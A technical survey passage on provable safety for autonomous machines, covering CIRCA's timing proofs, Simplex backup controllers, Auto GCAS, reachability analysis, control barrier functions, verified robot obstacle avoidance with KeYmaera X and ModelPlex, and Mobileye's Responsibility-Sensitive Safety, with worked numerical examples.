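Preemption ensures that an action happens in time, but an event between the sensor reading and the end of the action can still make the action inappropriate. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a program that demolishes a building with explosives. Sensors on the doors confirm that nobody is inside, but someone walks in after the reading and before the charges go off. The program followed its rule and ran on schedule. Checking the doors more often would not remove the danger, because some gap always remains between the reading and the explosion.

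The remedy is to use sensor readings with *predictive sufficiency*, meaning they show that a condition holds now and will keep holding until the action is complete. In the worst case, that takes the full execution time C of the test-action pair. For the demolition, Musliner and colleagues suggest a ring of sensors some metres outside the building. If test and detonation together take at most half a second, and nobody runs faster than ten metres per second, a ring more than five metres from the doors is enough. If nobody has crossed the ring at the time of the test, nobody can be inside when the charges explode.

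The same reading now supports a prediction because of two facts about the domain, the distance and a person's top speed. If either is wrong, the prediction fails. In 1995 the planner could not yet determine where it needed such readings, so the designer had to make sure they were included, and the proof relied on the designer having done so.

In Goldman and colleagues' version of the model, an action that takes effect in a state where its conditions don't hold counts as a failure, which the planner must rule out like any other. The planner can preempt the temporal transition that would cause the mismatch, choose another action, describe the states in more detail, or treat the current state as a failure and plan to avoid it. This is stricter than necessary, since many mistimed actions do no harm, but the designer no longer has to remember to look for the problem.

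### What a domain must offer

Like the other guarantees in this field, CIRCA's depends on a complete world model and adequate sensors. It also requires that every starting state is safe and that actions always succeed.

The last condition is hard to meet because grippers slip. Musliner and colleagues argue that any system with similar guarantees needs this condition, since acting on time is useless if the action may not work. They are right about absolute guarantees. A guarantee with a stated probability of failure could allow for a gripper that sometimes slips, but CIRCA's proof had no way to include such probabilities.

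The agent also needs a limited set of reactions that keeps it safe for as long as the planner takes. The robot arm can stack parts on the table and stop the belt when the table is full. The hospital cart can stand still. An aircraft has to keep moving, but it can fly in circles until its fuel runs low.

Sometimes no schedule can fit all the reactions that a plan needs. CIRCA detects this before it runs the plan, which is an advantage over systems that simply react as fast as they can. *CIRCA*, Musliner's doctoral thesis (1993), examines several possible compromises. The planner can ignore a threat of failure or an event, change the speed of a process, use a quicker method for the same action, or drop some of the tests. When parts arrive too fast for careful packing, Musliner has the arm temporarily stack them on the table.

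Of these compromises, stacking the parts gives up a task-level goal but keeps the proof intact. Leaving out a threat makes the timetable fit, but the proof no longer covers that threat, and the agent can only try to deal with it in its spare time. If the planner has to do this for every reaction, CIRCA is no better than any other reactive system.

The prototype did not meet all the conditions either, because its real-time subsystem ran under Unix, which could not strictly enforce the timing. The proofs held for the plans, but the program that ran them could still be late. In 1995, Musliner and colleagues were moving the subsystem to an operating system with predictable timing.

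### States that the plan did not foresee

A plan that covers only reachable states specifies no reaction for any other state, and it may trigger the wrong one if the world enters such a state. For example, the shortened test for pushing the button omits a condition that the action needs, which is harmless only as long as the model is correct.

Atkins, Durfee and Shin took up this problem in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (1997), using a simulated F-16 aircraft. Their version of CIRCA gives each temporal transition a probability that depends on how long its conditions have held. The planner must place an action before the probability of a failure exceeds a small number ε. If the scheduler cannot fit everything in, the planner drops the least likely transitions and tries again. This was a step towards bounding the probability of failure, but ε applies to each transition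 separately, so several small risks may add up to a larger one.

Atkins and Durfee look for three kinds of state that a plan does not handle:

- A *dead-end* state is safe, but the plan offers no way from it to the goal.
- A *removed* state is one that the planner found and then left out, because it was unlikely and the timetable was full.
- An *imminent-failure* state is one from which a known temporal transition leads to failure, but which the planner believed the agent could not reach, or had chosen to ignore.

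The real-time subsystem detects only what it tests for, so the planner must add tests for these states to the timetable. It lists the states of each kind and uses ID3 again to find a short test that separates them from the states in the plan. When one of these tests succeeds, the real-time subsystem sends the current state to the planner. The planner chooses a goal that is still possible from there. It then works out every state the agent might reach during planning and builds a new plan that covers all of them as starting points.

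In the seven runs Atkins and Durfee report, the aircraft flew a circuit around a runway, and its landing gear retracted without warning on the final approach. Both runs without detection ended in crashes, one when the aircraft landed on its belly and the other when it flew straight on until it ran out of fuel. With detection, the aircraft broke off the landing and flew round again. In three of these runs it had a command for lowering the gear, used it on the way and landed safely. In the other two it had no such command and could only keep circling, until the gear came down by itself in one and the fuel ran out in the other.

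The runs show that the mechanism works for a fault that fits it well. The planner already had a feature for the landing gear and a rule that landing without it means a crash. The planner cannot test for a feature that is missing from its model altogether, such as a glass door that the cart's scanner cannot see.

The larger gap is that nothing limits how long it takes to produce the new plan. Atkins and Durfee assume that the aircraft is high enough and far enough from the runway to wait for it, and they describe the reaction as "coincidentally real-time". The agent's safety again depends on how quickly a search finishes, which is the problem CIRCA was designed to remove. Atkins and Durfee suggest either limiting the time for replanning or preparing some reactions in advance.

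### Checking plans with timed automata

The proof by preemption compares two delays in a single state, but a delay may have started before the system entered that state. Goldman, Musliner and Pelican, in *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers*, give the example of a bomb in a room. Whether you can throw it out of the window in time depends on how fast you throw and how long its timer had been running before you reached it. With the emergency light, the planner could subtract the time already spent, because the three actions formed a chain. In a larger plan, many routes may lead to the same state, and each takes a different amount of time.

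Goldman and his co-authors therefore used a separate program, called a *model checker*, to answer the question. By 2001, CIRCA was translating its plans into *timed automata*, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. A clock measures the time since a chosen moment, such as when the light came on. The model checker explores every sequence of transitions that the clocks allow and reports whether any ends in failure.

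In *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces*, Goldman, Pelican and Musliner (2004) explain why they kept clocks out of the planner's own states. With n processes that each take up to k units of time, including clocks could multiply the number of states by kⁿ. For four processes of 30 seconds each, counted in whole seconds, that factor is 810,000. The real-time subsystem also has no clock, so it could not follow a plan that required it to act at a particular clock reading.

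The planner calls the model checker each time it chooses an action for a state. While the plan is incomplete, the checker assumes that a run ends safely if it reaches a state with no action yet. If the checker finds the plan unsafe even under this assumption, the planner has to revise one of its choices. A "safe" verdict is provisional until every reachable state has an action.

The checker also returns a *trace*, the sequence of states that led to the failure, which helps the planner repair the plan. Suppose the planner has chosen actions for states 1, 2 and 3, and then finds that no action in state 4 is quick enough to prevent a failure. If the trace runs directly from state 1 to state 4, changing the actions in states 2 and 3 cannot help, so the planner jumps back to state 1 and looks for an action that keeps the world from reaching state 4. The older method would first have tried every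 alternative in state 3, then every alternative in state 2. Goldman and colleagues proved that these jumps never skip over a safe plan, and they report large savings on difficult problems.

The later versions could also rely on some outside processes. The group took a test case from the Cassini mission to Saturn. The spacecraft needs a working inertial reference unit, an instrument for navigation, while its engine burns to bring it into orbit. It carries two, and either may break without warning. In Goldman and colleagues' description, the spacecraft can go too far off course as soon as 5 time units after the active instrument fails. Warming up the spare takes between 45 and 90 time units, so it has to be warm before the engine starts.

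CIRCA's original model treated every outside process as something that might never finish, so a plan could not depend on an instrument warming up. The group added *reliable* temporal transitions, which have a latest time at which they can occur as well as an earliest one.

The model checker takes all these delays from the user's description. A single figure works for a process such as an instrument warming up, but less well for a moving vehicle, because the time left before a collision changes continuously with speed and distance. The designer must either enter the shortest possible time, which makes the vehicle very cautious, or divide its speeds and positions into many more states.

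## Safe sets and backup controllers, from the late 1990s

CIRCA could run a plan only after proving that plan safe. Trained neural networks and large control programs full of special cases rarely come with such a proof. Control engineers found that they could still use these programs safely by proving that a much simpler program could always take over in time.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Many factories and defence systems ran on outdated computers because a faulty upgrade could be disastrous. Simplex was meant to let their operators install new software without having to trust it.

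Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. An unproven program sorts a list, and a checker examines the result before anyone uses it. If the result is wrong, the list is sorted again with bubble sort, a slow method that engineers can prove correct, so the final list is always right however bad the unproven program is. In slides on Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which share its title, Foo argues more broadly that building several different versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, and that what matters is having one simple, dependable core. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

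A cart can't undo a collision the way a computer can redo a sort, so a moving machine has to check each action before taking it.

### The Simplex architecture

The *advanced controller* is the program that engineers want to use but cannot prove safe. The *backup controller* is simple and proven. Its *recoverable region* is a set of failure-free states in which the backup controller, once in charge, can keep the system forever. This makes it a safe set, though one that belongs to a particular backup. A *decision module* chooses between the two controllers by means of a *switching test*:

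1. The decision module reads the current state, and the advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out which states that command could lead to before the next decision.
3. If all of them lie in the recoverable region, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The advanced controller can return once the system is safely back inside the region.

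*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) defines the danger that triggers a switch as leaving the region "within the next update period". The test has to look that far ahead because a system can become unrecoverable between decisions. Suppose the hospital cart rolls towards a wall at one metre per second and its backup controller can stop it in half a metre. At 0.6 metres from the wall, the cart is still recoverable, so a test of the present state alone would leave the advanced controller in charge. If the next decision comes 0.4 seconds later, the cart will be 0.2 metres from the wall, too close for the backup controller to stop it in time.

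The correct test adds the 0.4 metres the cart covers before the next decision to the 0.5 metres it needs for braking, so the backup must take over if the wall is less than 0.9 metres away. If sensing, deciding and engaging the brakes take another 0.3 seconds, that distance grows to 1.2 metres.

Some decision modules do not examine the proposed command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a timestep. The margin must allow for the worst command. If the cart can accelerate at one metre per second squared, it could cover 0.48 metres in 0.4 seconds and then need 0.98 metres to stop, so the backup would have to take over at 1.46 metres even without the extra 0.3 seconds. This test is simpler, but it interrupts the advanced controller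 more often.

The system is provably safe because it starts in the recoverable region and never leaves. At each decision, either the command is certain to keep the system there until the next decision, or the backup controller takes over and keeps it there.

This guarantee holds indefinitely, although the test checks only one period ahead. The cart on the slippery ramp passes a two-second check but fails the Simplex test, because it is too late for any backup controller to keep it safe.

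*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the proof assumes the backup controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects the machine only from faults in the advanced controller, so nothing triggers the brakes if an operating-system fault crashes the decision module.

### Finding a backup

Engineers also have to know where the recoverable region ends. One traditional method is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that the backup controller always reduces. All states below a suitable level of this quantity form a recoverable region, often an ellipsoid. This region is usually smaller than the one the backup controller could handle.

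According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some newer methods derive formulas in advance that predict one control period. Others check candidate commands while the machine runs, and use a stored safe command if the check does not finish in time.

In some situations, no backup exists. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous for a car, and a drone that has lost a motor may have no controller that can keep it in the air. Simplex can then only keep the machine out of such situations, and if it cannot, there is no safety guarantee to prove. A recoverable region can also be so small that the backup controller would control the machine most of the time, so some designs combine several backups.

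Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup controller beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Another school makes no assumptions about the backup's safety. The monitor can compensate by predicting, at every decision, what the backup would do from the current state. Engineers then need a trustworthy prediction rather than a proof that covers every state.

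### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA jointly developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses a backup controller to prevent such crashes. The pilot takes the place of the unproven advanced controller.

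A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes as coming at the last instant.

A warning alone would not be enough for a pilot who has blacked out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that pilots who black out under high acceleration are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover. At 600 miles per hour, an aircraft travels four and a half miles in those 27 seconds.

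The design rule has three parts, in order of priority. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide for people who build open-source versions, gives them as follows:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its reading of the aircraft's orientation, for example, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise steer into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. It stays passive unless a collision is imminent, because pilots turn off a system that keeps disturbing them.
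3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Avoiding the ground is the lowest priority, so the rule gives a weaker guarantee than a Simplex proof. Under uncertainty, the system does nothing. This order is probably right for a fighter, since the system can't save pilots who have turned it off, but it makes the protection depend on good sensor readings.

In June 2020, an F-22 pilot flying through cloud in Alaska rolled too far while looking at a display. The aircraft was upside down and diving at about 600 miles per hour when Auto GCAS took over at 13,520 feet above sea level. It finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the incident.

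Before the Air Force adopted the system, its research laboratory tested it in 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If these were independent trials, they would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.2% of recoveries fail under similar conditions, which is strong statistical evidence but not a proof.

Sources differ on the number of aircraft saved. The Aviationist's article of November 2025 gives an official Air Force total from 2022 of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the F-22 cases, the Alaskan one. In one of the other two, in 2016, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up himself. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division put the total at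 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots.

A single manoeuvre is enough for fighters because their engines are powerful. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn quickly, so the open-source design gives them at least three manoeuvres: a climb straight ahead, a climbing turn to the left and one to the right. The monitor must also determine which of these manoeuvres will clear the terrain.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

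With Simplex, engineers start from a backup controller and determine where it works. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead starts from the failure states and computes the largest safe set and the best backup action in every state.

The method treats control as a game between two players, the controller and the *disturbance*. The controller chooses how to brake and steer to avoid failure. The disturbance stands for everything the controller cannot choose, such as wind, slopes or another vehicle's movements, within limits that the designer sets. The method assumes that the disturbance acts to cause failure, because a controller that can cope with the worst possible wind can also cope with ordinary wind.

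Let ℓ(x) measure how far state x is from failure, with zero or a negative number for a failure state. The *value function* is

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest ℓ that occurs from x onwards.

V(x) is the smallest margin ever reached if the controller and the disturbance both play perfectly. In the full definition, the disturbance can react to the controller's current choice, which makes the result more cautious. If V(x) is positive, the controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does, but if it is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure.

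For the cart, let ℓ be its distance d from the wall. With brakes that slow it by one metre per second squared, a cart that rolls towards the wall at speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop, so

V = d − v²/2.

When the cart is 0.6 metres from the wall and moving at one metre per second, V is 0.1, and the cart can stop ten centimetres from the wall. If the disturbance is a slope that can weaken the braking by up to 0.2 m/s², the cart needs 0.625 metres to stop in the worst case, so V falls to −0.025 and the same state is no longer safe.

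For most machines, nobody can write down V as a formula, so a computer works it out on a grid of states. It begins by setting V equal to ℓ everywhere. Then it repeatedly updates every grid point:

new V(x) = the smaller of ℓ(x) and [max over controls, min over disturbances, of the old V(x′)],

where x′ is the state a short time later. The first round finds the states from which the disturbance can force a failure within one short step, the second finds those within two steps, and so on. Stopping after H rounds gives a guarantee for H steps. If the numbers stop changing, the guarantee has no horizon, apart from errors caused by the spacing of the grid. As the steps become infinitely short, the update turns into the Hamilton–Jacobi equation that gives the method its name. A similar backward calculation on finite models later produced safe sets from logical rules.

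While the machine runs, any controller may operate it as long as V stays well above zero until the next decision. Otherwise, the system applies the best control from the table.

The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the cart's distance and speed need 100², or 10,000, grid points. A drone with three position and three velocity variables needs 100⁶, or a trillion, and a machine with ten variables needs 100¹⁰.

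Better hardware helps somewhat. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's own graphics processor, which could let the robot recompute its safe set when its surroundings change. But a computer a hundred times faster can handle only one more variable in the same time, even with enough memory.

### Control barrier functions

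A *control barrier function* replaces the table with a single formula. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the states the machine may enter and negative elsewhere. The controller must then always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must do so. At the boundary itself, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot fall any further and the machine stays inside.

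A filter enforces the condition. At each control step, it takes the control u* that the advanced controller wants and solves

minimise |u − u*|² over all available controls u that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If the desired control meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it picks the nearest permitted control. For many machines, finding that control means solving a *quadratic program*, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve while the machine is moving. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) also includes the machine's task in the quadratic program, so that the machine pursues its goal subject to the safety condition.

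Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a wall, must keep a margin of 1 metre, and can set its speed directly. Let h be the distance minus the margin, so h = 3 − 1 = 2 metres. If the robot approaches at speed v, h shrinks at that speed, and dh/dt = −v. Take α(h) = 1 × h, a rate of 1 per second. The condition becomes

−v ≥ −2, or v ≤ 2 metres per second.

If the advanced controller commands 3 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 2. A command of 1.5 passes through unchanged. When the robot is 2 metres from the wall, the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre it is zero. If something pushes the robot to half a metre from the wall, h is −0.5 and the condition requires the robot to back away at half a metre per second or more.

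The condition must hold all the time, but a filter recalculates only at intervals. With a rate of 1 per second and a decision every 0.4 seconds, the robot moves at most 0.8 metres before the next decision and keeps its margin. With a rate of 4 per second, the filter would permit 8 metres per second, so the robot would cover 3.2 metres before the next decision and hit the wall. In this example, the rate multiplied by the decision period must not exceed 1.

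Limits on the actuators cause a more serious problem. The robot above could change its speed instantly, but suppose its brakes can slow it by at most one metre per second squared. At 5 metres from the wall, h is 4 and the condition permits 4 metres per second. To keep meeting the condition, the robot would have to brake four times as hard as it can. The filter then has no solution, and the robot needs 8 metres to stop, so it hits the wall.

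A better function includes the braking distance:

h = d − 1 − v²/2.

Under full braking, this h stays constant, because the braking distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall. Full braking therefore satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so the filter always has a solution. At 5 metres, the highest permitted speed is now about 2.8 metres per second. (Later projects had computers check braking-distance proofs of this kind.)

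The new h is the cart's value function from the game without a disturbance, minus the one-metre margin. With a control barrier function, the filter needs little computation, but the designer still has to find a valid function, which is hard for a machine with many joints or wheels. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) treats as separate topics limited actuators and rules about quantities that the control affects only indirectly, as brakes affect position only through speed.

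Rules can also conflict. If the cart must keep its distance from two people, one in front and one behind, and both walk towards it, there may be no control that satisfies both conditions. Engineers can then relax a condition, which keeps the filter working but gives up the proof, or switch to a backup such as a full stop.

The filter also doesn't guarantee liveness. If the ward is straight ahead behind a wall, the filter will hold the cart one metre from the wall for as long as the advanced controller keeps driving towards it.

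### Learned safe sets

Many researchers now train a neural network to approximate the value function instead of storing it on a grid. This makes machines with many state variables manageable. However, Tabbara (2025) explains in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that neither the learned values nor the backup policy that comes with them is guaranteed to be correct, so a state with a positive learned value may still lead to failure.

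One correction is to demand a higher value. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the learned safe set as only a candidate. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that measures a model's errors on fresh examples, to find a correction δ. The corrected safe set contains only the states whose learned value exceeds δ. The guarantee is that, with confidence at least 1 − β,

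P(V(x) ≤ 0, for x drawn at random from the corrected set) ≤ ε.

Here V is the true value function. In the simplest case, engineers fix δ in advance, draw states at random from the corrected set, and find that every one is truly safe. To claim ε = 1% with 99.9% confidence, they need 688 such states, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001. This number does not depend on how many state variables the machine has, which is the method's main attraction. But a bad network needs a large δ, and then little of the safe set may be left.

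The same correction works for control barrier functions. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) trains a network to serve as one and subtracts δ from its output. Because δ is constant, this moves the boundary inwards but doesn't change how the function varies between states, so the filter can use it as before. Tabbara also examines whether several independently trained networks make a better filter than one.

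*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that several earlier methods guarantee coverage only on average over the possible sets of test examples. An engineer has just one such set, which may be misleading. The paper instead guarantees coverage for the reachable set actually computed, with a stated confidence. The guarantee with β above has the same form.

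A computed set can also have a high probability of coverage but the wrong shape. It may contain 99% of the states that a machine can reach and still miss a long, thin region that extends far towards an obstacle. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) identifies extra conditions on the geometry, the dynamics and the sample density under which good coverage also implies an accurate shape. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate where the next samples would be most useful, rather than drawing them all blindly.

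Sometimes engineers don't know the equations of motion either. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a network to predict the machine's movements and estimates how large its errors may be. It then checks, at a chosen confidence level, whether the machine will stay in its safe set for K steps, and trains the policy to pass this check. Other groups compute reachability in representations learned from camera images.

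The error bounds in all these methods apply to random states, which may differ from the states that a machine visits. With ε = 1%, up to one in a hundred states in the corrected set may be unsafe, and these probably lie near its boundary, where a small error can make an unsafe state look safe. A cart that keeps to the middle of the corridor may never enter such a state, but if the advanced controller always drives as fast and as close to the wall as the filter permits, the cart may enter one on every trip.

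## Machine-checked proofs and online verification, from 2013

A test on randomly drawn states can miss a dangerous one. A mathematical proof covers every state its model allows, but proofs about braking vehicles and walking people are long, and it is easy to overlook a case when writing them by hand. At Carnegie Mellon University, André Platzer and his colleagues write such proofs in a formal logic so a computer can check every step. In road traffic, where nobody can list all the situations beforehand, other groups have the vehicle's computer check each planned movement during the drive.

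### Differential dynamic logic

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) introduces *differential dynamic logic* (dL), which describes an agent and its surroundings as a *hybrid program*. A hybrid program resembles an ordinary computer program, but one of its instructions lets time pass while positions and speeds change according to a differential equation. Other instructions set a variable, test a condition, choose freely between two options, or repeat a block any number of times.

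The free choices keep the proofs general. A designer can write "accelerate or brake" without specifying how the controller decides, and the proof then holds for every controller that picks one of the two. Similarly, a pedestrian in the model can walk in any direction.

A typical safety statement in dL has the form

start condition → [(control; motion)*] domain rule.

The square brackets mean "after every run of the program inside", and the star means "any number of rounds". If the start condition holds, the rule holds after any number of rounds of control and motion, so the statement has no time horizon. The motion may end at any instant, so the statement also covers the time between two decisions.

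A computer cannot go through infinitely many rounds, so the proof relies on a *loop invariant*, a formula J that stays true from one round to the next. The prover has to establish three things:

1. The start condition implies J.
2. If J holds, it still holds after one more round.
3. J implies the domain rule.

The states that satisfy J form a safe set, written as a formula rather than stored on a grid.

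Finding J takes some thought. Platzer's example is a ball that someone drops from height H and that loses no energy when it bounces. The rule is that its height x stays between 0 and H. This rule cannot serve as its own invariant, because it leaves out the speed, and a ball at half that height could be moving upwards fast enough to pass H. Platzer's invariant includes the speed v:

2gx = 2gH − v² and x ≥ 0,

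where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To show that the equation survives the flight, the prover compares the rates at which its two sides change. The left side changes at 2gv and the right side at −2v·(−g), which is the same, so the prover never has to calculate the ball's path. And since v² cannot be negative, x cannot exceed H.

A program called KeYmaera X checks these proofs and finds many of the steps itself. A bug in its search routines cannot produce a false proof, because every step has to pass through a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code. The remaining statements about real-number arithmetic go to outside programs, which users normally have to trust as well. A computer can in principle decide all such statements, but the time needed can grow extremely fast. Engineers have used KeYmaera X on railway systems and on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

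### The gap a robot needs

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a series of such statements for wheeled robots. Their robot makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, and it may stay stopped if it is already at rest, but it may accelerate only if the gap to the nearest obstacle is large enough.

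The required gap follows from the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for a whole cycle and must then brake to a halt. Let v be its speed, A its greatest acceleration and b its braking. During the cycle it covers vε + ½Aε² and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Aε)²/2b. If the obstacle doesn't move, the gap must therefore exceed

vε + ½Aε² + (v + Aε)²/2b,

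which Mitsch and colleagues rearrange as

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + εv).

A robot moving at 10 metres per second can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and its cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates for one cycle, it covers 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 metres per second. It then needs 10.4 metres to stop, so the gap must be more than about 11.4 metres. For the hospital cart, the same formula gives 1.46 metres, the distance at which its backup controller had to take over.

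The loop invariant is that the gap exceeds v²/(2b), the stopping distance at the current speed. It holds at first because the robot starts at rest and clear of the obstacle. If the robot brakes, the gap shrinks no faster than the stopping distance. If it accelerates, the test ensures that the gap at the end of the cycle still exceeds the new stopping distance. The gap therefore stays above zero, so the robot never touches the obstacle.

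Mitsch and colleagues proved this for every value of v, A, b and ε, and for robots that drive along curves. They had to supply the invariants by hand, but the prover found 85% of the steps automatically.

In dL, a decision takes no time. All delays, including the program's computation time, must fit within ε. The proof assumes that they do, so somebody has to establish the worst-case execution time separately.

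### At rest when contact occurs

Once obstacles can move, no robot can promise to avoid every collision, because somebody may run into it while it stands in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove *passive safety*, which means that the robot is at rest if contact occurs. Its only assumption about other people and vehicles is a top speed V. While the robot goes through its cycle and brakes, an obstacle may approach by up to

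V(ε + (v + Aε)/b),

so the robot must add this distance to the gap. If nothing in the building moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot above takes at most 2.14 seconds to stop and needs 4.3 metres more.

This covers the nurse who walked towards the hospital cart. Passive safety limits the cart to about 0.42 metres per second in that situation, even if it never accelerates. That is less than half its former speed, and she can still bump into the cart once it has stopped.

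A passively safe robot may stop where others cannot avoid it, such as just around a blind corner. Mitsch and colleagues call this going "kamikaze". Their *passive friendly safety* requires the robot to leave enough room for an obstacle to react and brake. To prove it, they must show that the robot always stops in time and that the obstacle then has at least one way to stop without a collision.

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | Assumption about others | Gap at 10 m/s |
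|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | it never touches an obstacle | nothing else moves | 11.4 m |
| Passive safety | it is at rest if contact occurs | top speed of 2 m/s | 15.7 m |
| Passive friendly safety | it also leaves others room to stop | they also react within 0.5 s and brake at 2 m/s² or more | 17.7 m |

A robot that cannot see behind itself needs a different safety condition, *passive orientation safety*, which makes it responsible only for obstacles within its field of view. The robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path, and anything approaching from outside that area must keep clear of it. This division of responsibility makes sense on a road with lanes, but probably less so in a crowded hospital.

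### ModelPlex

All these theorems are about models. Platzer remarks that renaming the bouncing-ball proof file to "car" would not make any car safer. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the fact that every model deviates from the real world. In an earlier version of the paper, Mitsch and Platzer wrote that "all bets are off" if the deviation matters.

ModelPlex is a method for detecting when a running machine deviates from its proved model. KeYmaera X derives a run-time monitor from the model. The monitor is a formula that compares two successive readings of every relevant variable, and it is true if the model allows a transition from the old values to the new ones. KeYmaera X also proves the formula correct. The robot then only has to insert its measurements and do some arithmetic, without solving differential equations.

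For the passively safe robot, the formula checks that no obstacle is faster than V. It always accepts full braking, but accepts acceleration only if the gap is large enough for passive safety. Platzer compares the monitor's role with that of the decision module in Simplex, but a ModelPlex monitor also checks whether the physical world behaves as the model predicts. The monitor for the bouncing ball raises an alarm when he applies it to a real ball, because real balls lose energy at each bounce.

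The cause of an alarm determines what the proof still guarantees. If the controller proposes an unsafe command, the monitor blocks it before it reaches the motors, and the robot brakes instead. The loop invariant still holds, so passive safety does too.

A monitor can detect that the physical world has departed from the model only after it has happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the monitor raises the alarm at the earliest possible moment, but recovery would be certain only if the backup action had begun when the violation started. Suppose a robot accelerates when the gap to a person is just large enough to be safe at the assumed approach speed of 2 metres per second, but the person runs towards it at 3. The monitor may detect this 0.1 seconds later. The robot brakes at once, but it is still moving at about 2.5 metres per second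 when they collide.

The outcome is worse if the brakes themselves depart from the model, because the backup action depends on them. Designers can allow for this with a larger gap: if braking may drop to 80% of its normal strength, the gap for a stationary obstacle grows from 11.4 to 14.0 metres. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a margin of this kind is sufficient, and did the same for errors in measured position and speed. Without such tolerances, ordinary sensor noise would constantly trigger the monitor.

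The formulas also assume exact real numbers, but a processor rounds them. A gap slightly below the limit could round up and pass the test. The tool VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it, and translates the monitor into machine code through a chain of programs proved correct. According to WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, KeYmaera X handles the proof about the model and another prover, Isabelle/HOL, handles the proofs about intervals.

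### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Passive safety suits a cart in a corridor, but a car that halts on a motorway endangers itself and others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, instead proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). This model requires that a car never cause an accident.

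They argued that test drives could not establish this. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If the public expects machines to be a thousand times safer, a maker would have to drive a billion hours, or some 30 billion miles, to gather the evidence. Even that proves little, since a car that crashes once in N hours on average has about a 37% chance of completing N hours without a crash. After any change to the planning software, the maker would have to start the count again. The industry standard, ISO 26262, covered hardware failures and software bugs, but no standard covered a car whose software runs as designed and makes a dangerous decision.

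The central rule of RSS is a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. The front car may suddenly brake hard. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, may still accelerate during that time, and then brakes, though perhaps less hard. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, a for the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_min for the braking it is certain to apply and b_max for the hardest braking expected of the front car, the distance is

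d_min = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if this is negative. If the front car is standing still, the last term vanishes and the formula becomes the one for the robot and a stationary obstacle.

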